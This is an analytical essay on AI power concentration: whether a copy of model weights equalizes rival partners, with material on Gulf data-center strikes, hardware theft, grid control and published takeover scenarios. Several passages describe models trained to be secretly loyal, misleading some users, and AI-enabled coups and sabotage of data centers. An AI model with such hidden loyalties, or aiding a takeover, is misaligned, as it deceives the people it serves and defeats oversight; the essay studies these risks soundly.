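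On September 15 Amazon said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, but was still working on two others in the Emirates. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* quotes the company as saying it had "exhausted every option" for recovering data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time. Most customers in the Emirates had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

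Amazon still owned the damaged sites and had the staff, the credentials and plenty of money, but it could not get them working within six months. Iran gained no compute from the strikes. Customers with a second copy of their files could carry on at another site, which also fits the contrast between weights and chips.

The strikes are weaker evidence about partners in one government. Iran launched more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates during the war, and B would have nothing similar unless it commanded part of the armed forces. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the sites' guards, fences and cameras were meant to keep out intruders. But these were ordinary cloud facilities. AI data centers tend to be much larger, which makes them easier to hit, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least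 $50 billion.

#### The threat to the Stargate site

About a month after the strikes, Iran named American technology companies as possible military targets. It then threatened to destroy a $30 billion data center in the Emirates that was part of Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large sites. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that the attack never happened.

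The threat may still have had an effect. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a giant complex in Abu Dhabi, but by September it had not signed a lease. OpenAI did not comment, so it is unclear how much the danger of attack had to do with this. Doug Madory, an internet analyst quoted in Hindustan Times, compared data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, where hitting two scares off the others. But Amazon and Microsoft said in August that they would still open data centers in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year.

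### A model of compute as a target

The strikes took place while two American researchers were modeling how countries compete for AI capability. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, presents a diagram of causes and effects rather than a simulation. Its main inputs are chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers. The model builds up from server cabinets to data centers and then national totals.

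Investments in different inputs take different amounts of time to produce results, so a country with plenty of chips may stop growing because it is short of water or power. Its rival has the same kinds of inputs and can try to increase its own or damage the other country's.

The model measures a country's AI power by its total compute and number of frontier models, and its sovereignty by the fraction of each that comes from the country's own sources. The compute fraction resembles a partner's share of compute. Clancy and Naugle compare a country that relies on foreign data centers to an air force that uses another country's airfield, because either owner can refuse access.

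The model also includes estimates for 11 large sites, based on Epoch AI's data. The last column gives newer estimates from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Site | Equivalent in Nvidia H100 chips | Power in the model | Power, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Rainier, New Carlisle, Indiana | 471,566 | 751 MW | 1,037 MW |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 254,674 | 295 MW | 824 MW |
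| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 280,838 | 279 MW | 946 MW |

Epoch AI says its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Colossus 2 is an example of this uncertainty, as Epoch AI lists it at 1,246 megawatts on another page. These figures cover computing hardware but not cooling.

Clancy and Naugle also estimate that Project Rainier uses 458,110 liters of cooling water, but they don't give a time period. They multiplied 751 megawatts by 0.61 liters per kilowatt-hour, so the figure must be per hour, or about 11 million liters a day. They put the floor space at about 585,000 square feet, or roughly ten American football fields, which is a very small area for such a large part of a country's compute.

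The model leaves out advances in chipmaking and training efficiency, poisoned training data, and tampering with chip supplies. It does not account for the other uses a country might have for its water and electricity. Some of its numbers are arbitrary, such as the assumption that five frontier models make a new generation of AI.

The bigger limitation for A, B and C is that each country in the model acts as a single party. If A took every data center from B and C, the national total would stay the same. A rival in the model can also damage a country's inputs but not capture them, which fits two distant countries better than partners in the same capital.

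### What thieves can carry away

A whole data center is very hard to move, but thieves have been stealing equipment on its way there. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an NBC report in which technology executives and investigators put U.S. losses from thefts in transit at more than $100 million since June 2026. The two best-documented cases, shipments bound for Georgia and Texas, were worth $13 million and $10 million. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* adds a $38 million theft in Reno this year but doesn't give the month. Even if all three belong in the total, about $39 million would have to come from less prominent cases.

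The estimate is plausible when compared with all cargo theft. The freight-security firm CargoNet put total losses in the United States and Canada at $304.6 million in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, losses from June to October would be about $500 million, and data-center equipment would account for a fifth of that. Electronics made up 22% of cargo thefts in 2025, according to figures from another firm, Overhaul, cited by Fortune (2026), although that is a share of the number of thefts rather than of their value.

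Overhaul also estimates that thieves have taken more than $150 million in AI equipment this year. Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses* attributes this figure to CargoNet, but Finance.ua's *В США похитили оборудование для ИИ и дата-центров* credits Overhaul, whose founder Land Line quotes. Overhaul's claim that thefts of more than $30 million happen every week cannot be right if the yearly total is near $150 million, because five such weeks would reach that total.

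Both companies sell protection against theft, and outsiders have had trouble checking individual cases. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* reports that WIRED could not confirm two thefts in California with five law enforcement agencies, although two freight-security specialists corroborated them. I would treat $100 million as only a rough estimate.

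Losses on this scale would barely weaken A. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $550,000, so $100 million would buy around 1,450 chips, less than 1% of the number at Colossus 1. The number of missing chips is probably much lower, because the thieves also took copper wire, memory and routers. A lost shipment might still hold up an expansion, and delays can cost a company several times as much as the equipment.

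#### What loose chips are worth

The same quantity of equipment would greatly increase B's compute. A top AI rack costs about $3 million, so a $30 million truckload would contain ten. If each had 72 chips, as Nvidia's GB300 racks do, B would go from eight chips to more than 700. At the rate estimated earlier, B could run at least 27,000 instances instead of 300.

But B couldn't run ten training racks in a basement. Clancy and Naugle report that such racks draw 100 kilowatts or more each and need liquid cooling above that level. Ten would draw at least a megawatt, and many older data centers would have to be rebuilt to hold them. A single eight-chip server is much easier to accommodate, and it already contains the links between its chips.

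Larger groups of chips also need networking equipment. In April, thieves stole 34,560 optical cables and 96 network switch modules that were being shipped to Texas, according to TechSpot. Without such parts, B could run a separate copy of the model on each server but could not combine the servers efficiently for training.

Stolen chips are worth a lot to anyone who can sell them, even someone without a data center. A B300 server sells for more than $1.1 million in China, twice the American price, because export controls keep supply short. One industry specialist estimates that six or seven in ten stolen shipments of all kinds go abroad, but IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* notes that nobody has publicly established where particular loads of data-center equipment ended up. Stolen equipment can also be difficult to sell because buyers who spend millions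 usually want proof of ownership, according to TechRadar's *AI data center supplies hit by cargo thieves*.

All of this evidence concerns equipment in transit. It shows that chips can be moved by the truckload before they are installed, but it is little help in judging how easily B could remove them from a guarded building that A was using.

### Electricity as a separate point of control

Whoever supplies the electricity can stop A's chips without owning any of them. The computing hardware at New Carlisle alone can draw more power than the city of San Diego, which averages about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI normally adds about 20% for cooling and other needs at Amazon's sites, bringing the site's total to about 1,240 megawatts. Quartz (2026) compares one gigawatt to the output of a large nuclear plant, so A could not quietly find another supplier of that size.

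Backup generators would not help for long unless fuel kept arriving. A diesel generator produces about four kilowatt-hours per liter, so running New Carlisle at full power would burn more than seven million liters a day, or around 250 tanker trucks. The air base at Incirlik ran on generators for a week, but it needed far less power. A could make its fuel last longer by shutting down most of the chips, but it would then lose most of its advantage over B.

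The Shapley value gives a rough idea of what control over the electricity supply is worth. It gave A the whole payoff when everyone had the weights and A had all the chips. If the job also needs an electricity supplier, E, then A and E each receive 1/2 of the payoff. If either of two suppliers would be enough, A receives 2/3 and each supplier 1/6. A recovers the whole payoff only if it controls its own power and fuel.

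A could install gas turbines on site as a second source of power. xAI used gas turbines in Memphis while it waited for enough power from the grid. With turbines, A could run without the grid company's cooperation, but it would depend on a gas supplier and the people who maintain the turbines. If the same ministry regulates gas and electricity, the gas supplier may not be independent of the grid company.

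Officials who approve new connections also have control, but it takes effect more slowly. A pause on approvals, like the one the next governor of Texas campaigned for, would not necessarily affect a site that is already running. But A would have trouble expanding, and its share of compute would fall if B or C could build elsewhere. Clancy and Naugle add that a foreign rival could stir up existing local resentment against the power and water projects a site needs.

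Control over electricity is good for denying compute but much less useful for allocating it. An operator can stop one customer's work and leave the rest running, but if B orders the grid company to cut off A's site, the cut also stops C's work there and any work B still has. B's threat to cut the power would therefore be most believable after A had thrown B out, when B had nothing left at the site to lose.

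### What denial does to the balance of power

The threat of denying A the use of its compute gives B some of the deterrent power that a copy of the weights may not provide. B could impose heavy losses on A for a betrayal without winning control of that compute. Governments can reason the same way when they threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project.

In the earlier contest, A had reason to fight B when its 70% share of the compute gave it a 0.93 chance of winning. But if fighting destroyed more than about a quarter of the prize, A could expect to end up with less than the 70% it already had, so it would do better to keep the peace. If compute was most of the prize, a conflict that put the main data center out of use for six months could easily destroy that much.

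This weakens the infrastructure position but does not make the partners equal. B's ability to do damage would depend on whom B could persuade or command, and A could gradually replace those people with its own. A copy of the weights would add little to that ability, because a partner with no allies might still have no way to reach the site, and one who controlled the power company could threaten it without a copy.

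The threat also restrains A only if A believes that betrayal would trigger it. Help Net Security notes that cyber operations against a site leave less evidence of who was responsible than a physical strike does. If A's data center failed, A might blame B for something C or a foreign government had done. A could then retaliate against B even if B had never made a threat, and C might see an advantage in that.

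A could make itself less vulnerable by spreading its chips across several sites. Amazon's cloud operates in 39 regions, and the strikes in the Gulf caused only local disruption. Suppose an opponent has a 50% chance of stopping any one site, and each attempt is independent. A's chance of losing all its compute would fall from 50% with one site to about one in a thousand with ten equal sites. A would still lose half its compute on average, but the remaining half would be thousands of times what B has on one server.

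The sites have to be far enough apart that one event can't stop them all. Amazon divides each region into at least three separate zones, but all within 100 kilometers of each other. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that damage across several zones took the Bahrain region offline. Sites that share a power grid or an unreliable ministry could also fail together. Officials in the Emirates have suggested building underground and installing drone defenses, which might protect a single site better but would make it much more expensive.

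If A disperses its chips, it can put a copy of the weights at every site and answer citizens' requests from whichever sites are running. Training a new model across distant sites is harder because it usually requires large numbers of chips to exchange data constantly. A might therefore keep its research at one or two very large sites and accept that an attack on them could set it back by months.

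With more sites, A also has to trust more people, because each site needs its own operators and guards, and probably a locally controlled power supply. The manager of a remote site with its own turbines and a copy of the weights would have much of what A used against B, and might soon no longer need A.

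## What published scenarios assume about shared or stolen weights

A ruling group would need to trust fewer people if AI systems did the work of its guards, operators and officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from this possibility and examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state.

Nobody has yet done this, so their account is a judgment about systems that do not exist. Davidson put the chance of such a coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". The same caution applies to three other works that discuss who would gain from advanced AI. Each relies on assumptions about weights and compute that largely determine how its story ends.

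### Exclusive access and what sharing means

Davidson and his co-authors think a small group would still struggle to seize a country if everyone had equally capable AI, because others could use it to resist. The danger comes from exclusive access, which they expect to develop both between and within AI projects. Rising costs, a government merger of AI companies or one company's sudden lead could leave very few projects at the frontier. Within a project, AI systems could replace the researchers who now need the best models, after which only a few executives or officials might have access. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson adds that a company would have exclusive access by default, while a head of state would have to intervene in the company's work to get it.

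Their remedy is to share AI capabilities with several independent parties. By this they mean letting people use a model under supervision, rather than giving them the weights. How widely to share depends on the capability:

- Strategic advice should usually be available to everyone.
- Hacking ability should go first to people who protect critical systems.
- Employees and auditors should have the ability to do AI research.
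- Few people should have military capabilities, and several government bodies should oversee them.

For models without safety restrictions, Forethought suggests an interface that records every use, or a rule that several people must approve access. Of the three partners, B would have an account on A's machines and a say over how the others used their accounts, but no copy of the weights.

Equal accounts would not be enough if A had most of the compute. Davidson and his co-authors warn that sharing a model may still leave a few people with exclusive access to its best performance. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from around 20% to around 80% when it used more compute per problem. For AI research, they want no team or group of executives to have a large advantage in either models or compute.

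### Whose orders a copy follows

Unlike in the cases so far, B's copy might be less useful to B than A's copy is to A. Davidson and his co-authors describe how whoever controls a model's training might make it secretly loyal to them, so that it appears to help everyone while working for one person. A model loyal to A could do its best for A but give B poor work and mislead B about strategy. If B relied on it, B might be worse off than with no copy at all.

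They think it would be very hard to do this to a prominent model today without anyone noticing. Researchers have trained models to hide their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Doing this secretly could become easier once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, because fewer people would see what went into them.

One proposed safeguard is to compute a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and store it in several places. B could use the fingerprint to check that its file was identical to A's, but could not use it to detect a loyalty that was already in the weights when the fingerprint was computed.

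A second, independently trained model would be a better check. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that two laboratories could have their models inspect each other, or that one company's model could control a military robot while another's could shut it down. Three copies of the same model can't check each other this way, because any hidden loyalty would be in all of them. So copying may make A, B and C equally capable but leave all three exposed to whoever trained the model. They would be safer from that person with three independently trained models, even if two were slightly worse.

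On the other hand, a copy can be evidence. Davidson points out that someone might invent a better test for secret loyalties years later and apply it to stored weights. A plotter would therefore want to stop others from testing the model. If B has a copy, even with very few chips, A has to consider that B may eventually discover what A did to the model. This would restrain A only if someone could still punish A.

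Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, raised a different reason for restraint. An executive who had built a secretly loyal model should worry that it was secretly pursuing its own goals instead, and even a 5% chance of this might deter someone who already had a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced, because he expects people to be able to train secret loyalties into models well before models can hide their own goals unaided, and he thinks a company could run tests that the model had never learned to pass. But he agreed that a plotter would probably have to deploy the model in military systems faster than rivals did, and that fear of losing control might prevent this.

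#### What happens to the allies

Today even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought argues that a coup leader with sufficiently capable AI could replace everyone, including close allies. In the coalition models discussed earlier, partners stay together partly because each fears being removed next. Those models do not cover whether A still needs B to run a ministry or command troops. If AI can do B's job, B has to rely on whatever it can still withhold or damage.

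B could not simply use its own model in A's institutions. When Filan suggested that opponents might substitute their AI for the president's, Davidson replied in the interview that the government would control the robots and decide what software they ran. The opponents' AI could analyze and recommend but would have no legal authority to act. His answer extends the infrastructure position from data centers to every machine and office where a model is used.

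### A stolen model in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes what might happen if a rival got a complete copy of a model's weights and also had a lot of compute. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and begins to concentrate it at one enormous site.

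In the scenario AI 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain was trying to protect itself against criminals and disloyal employees, which is level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, but was far from able to stop a determined state. After the theft, the Chinese company DeepCent has a similar model and researchers who are nearly as good, but only half of OpenBrain's compute.

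The copy does not make the two companies equal for long. By March, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of the next model, Agent-3. Together they do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. OpenBrain's research becomes only about four times as fast, because other things besides programming limit it. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and DeepCent is about two months behind.

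Over a two-month lead, a system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person does more than eight years' worth of human thinking. Whether the copy has kept DeepCent competitive therefore depends on the task. DeepCent could still be close enough to threaten OpenBrain but have little chance of understanding or stopping what the newer model was doing.

The scenario's compute supplement suggests that a rival with less compute could still have a large AI workforce. It forecasts that the leading company will have 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027, and that the company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on about 6% of that compute. On these figures, a rival with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could also run about a million copies if it used all its chips for this. The leader could still run many more whenever it chose, and it would have chips left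 over for research.

Compute becomes more valuable to the characters after the theft. In one of the story's two endings, the US government makes OpenBrain's American competitors sell it most of their chips, which raises OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. Proponents of the infrastructure position would expect this, but Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed in writing the story that compute speeds up research, so the ending is not independent evidence for that position.

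The same ending comes closer to the situation of A, B and C when it turns to the committee of officials and executives that oversees OpenBrain. A few members fantasize about taking over the world. A small group could secretly change the document that tells the models whom to obey, and then betray the rest of the committee, even if every member had access to the same model and data centers.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. It found that progress on the measures it could quantify had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, events the scenario places in February 2027 would happen around early 2028. The grading does not show whether a thief with half the compute would stay two months behind.

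### Deterrence by sabotage

In *AI 2027*, the United States responds to the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has sealed off its main site. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have more confidence in sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable its project before it succeeded, and that each state would hold back because it knew this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

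A rival could respond first with spying and covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally with threats to bomb the data centers. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make this sequence clear in advance and to build data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The nuclear comparison can mislead, because a nuclear state deters attack with weapons that would survive and strike back, while a state in this arrangement holds back because its own AI project would not survive. Its rival could threaten sabotage with hackers, spies or missiles, even without an advanced model. Exchanging weights would therefore make it no harder for either state to sabotage the other's data centers.

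Protected missiles are supposed to make nuclear deterrence more stable, because neither side can gain by striking first. Protecting a data center has the opposite effect. If nobody could damage A's site, A would be free of the threat meant to restrain it, and B would have good reason to fear what A planned to do next.

The main objections concern whether states could make such threats work:

- **Seeing the danger.** Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state may not know how close its rival is. Chips and buildings are visible, but a better training method is not. A state could attack over a false alarm or miss the real breakthrough.
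- **Risking a war.** Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), questioned the analogy with mutual assured destruction and worried about escalation. A government might not believe that its rival would bomb a data center in a nuclear-armed country.
- **Doing lasting damage.** The victim of an attack may have other sites, and will almost certainly have other copies of its weights. Sabotage may then buy only some months.

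Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfectly clear limits. This reasonably answers the complaint that nobody has defined exactly what would trigger an attack, but it helps less when a state cannot tell whether its rival has gone too far. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf show that an attack can do lasting damage, stopping a data center for more than half a year, but Amazon had no comparable means of retaliating.

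The strategy also calls for governments to keep both chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists. A terrorist group might need only a copy of the weights and a modest server, whereas a state that wants lasting dominance needs large sites that others can attack.

### Compute as a basis of national power

Sabotage threatens only those who depend on compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that every powerful country soon will. The paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is mainly about how democracies can attract data centers. It argues that a country that hosts data centers can tax them, regulate them and decide who uses them. A country that relies on foreign data centers may lose access to them in a crisis, when it needs them most.

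They say that AI capabilities "cannot be stockpiled". A country can store a weights file, but they expect a version running in a local data center to fall behind without updates from its foreign provider, though they do not say how quickly.

They also recognize that hosting a data center is different from controlling it. If an American company builds one in Kenya, Kenya can inspect and tax it but does not automatically control the models inside, and the chips would still come from abroad. But they think a country with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm to others by credibly threatening to take it offline. A partner such as C, with a small share of the group's compute, might have some power over A for the same reason.

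The paper includes a detailed financial model, which tests a narrower claim. It estimates what an identical 100-megawatt data center would be worth to its owner in ten countries over twelve years. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Estimate the cost of chips, construction, power, staff and taxes in each country.
2. Estimate how long it takes to get from project approval to the first running chips.
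3. Assume that a chip initially rents for $10 an hour, that customers use 70% of the capacity, and that the owner replaces the chips every four years.
4. Discount future income by about 6% a year, after inflation, and add an estimate of what the site is worth at the end.

In the United States, the result is about $10 billion. A one-year delay reduces it by about $550 million, more than the $441 million lost if electricity prices double. The United Arab Emirates ranks first, before accounting for the war with Iran, and the United States ranks second. Germany ranks last because its projects take 42 months to start running, compared with 22 in the Emirates and 24 in the United States.

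Phillips-Robins and colleagues call these conclusions tentative because much of the data is proprietary and future chip prices are uncertain. More importantly for the partners, the model measures returns to investors, not how much national power a country gains from a megawatt, so the case for compute as a source of national power rests on the paper's political argument.

If B lost access to A's data center and could not rent or seize another, building one would take far too long to help in the immediate struggle. Even in the fastest of the ten countries, a company with money and official approval needs nearly two years to start running a site with about a third of Colossus 1's capacity.

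### How the four accounts compare

The accounts disagree less about compute than about what a copy is worth and how long a lead lasts.

| | Does a copy equalize? | Does compute decide? | How long does an advantage last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Shared use helps, but not if one party has most of the compute or the model's secret loyalty | In part; loyalty and control of institutions also matter | Possibly years, if a government centralizes development |
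| *AI 2027* | It keeps a well-equipped thief close | Largely, along with research skill | About two months, but with very fast progress |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | It has little effect on deterrence between states | It gives rivals something to attack | Rivals try to end it before it becomes decisive |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | No, because a local version goes out of date | Largely, along with ownership, talent and data | As long as a country keeps building quickly |

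None of the four scenarios supports the idea that a copy of the weights alone would make a weak party equal to a strong one. They don't test that idea independently, though, because all four assume that advanced AI will be extremely valuable and that more compute will make it more valuable. If returns to compute fell off quickly, DeepCent might catch up, and a country with fewer data centers might lose very little.

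### Rivals inside one project

Most of these arguments concern states or companies that have their own sites, staff and funding. A partner who has worked only in A's data center might have none of these at the moment of a split.

Sharing machines may also let the partners learn more about each other. A state may struggle to see what its rival is training, but B might learn a great deal just by talking to A's engineers or looking at the job schedule. This weakens the observability objection to sabotage, although sabotage would also stop B's own work.

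A could also learn what B was planning. Forethought recommends recording how people use powerful models and showing the records to several trusted parties, so that nobody can plot in secret. If only A can read the records, they protect A but not B. When B asks the shared model whether A is likely to betray B, A may see the question. A private copy on a small server would let B ask without A knowing, even if B could run only a few instances.

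If the partners fought, their shares of compute might not decide the outcome either. In the interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side, so a minority can succeed by making everyone believe that it has already won. Davidson thinks something similar could happen with military AI. If 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% might be enough. For A, B and C, the outcome would depend heavily on whether the group's systems obeyed A, followed a majority or stopped working when the partners disagreed. They might never have discussed this while they were getting along.

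A's lead over B could also grow much faster than the gap between countries has grown so far. Davidson gives a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three recent years. Forethought compares that much progress to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If the acceleration happened only inside A's project, open models would be no substitute for B's copy of the weights. The copy would then be most useful in the first weeks after a break, when B would also have had the least time to find somewhere to run it.
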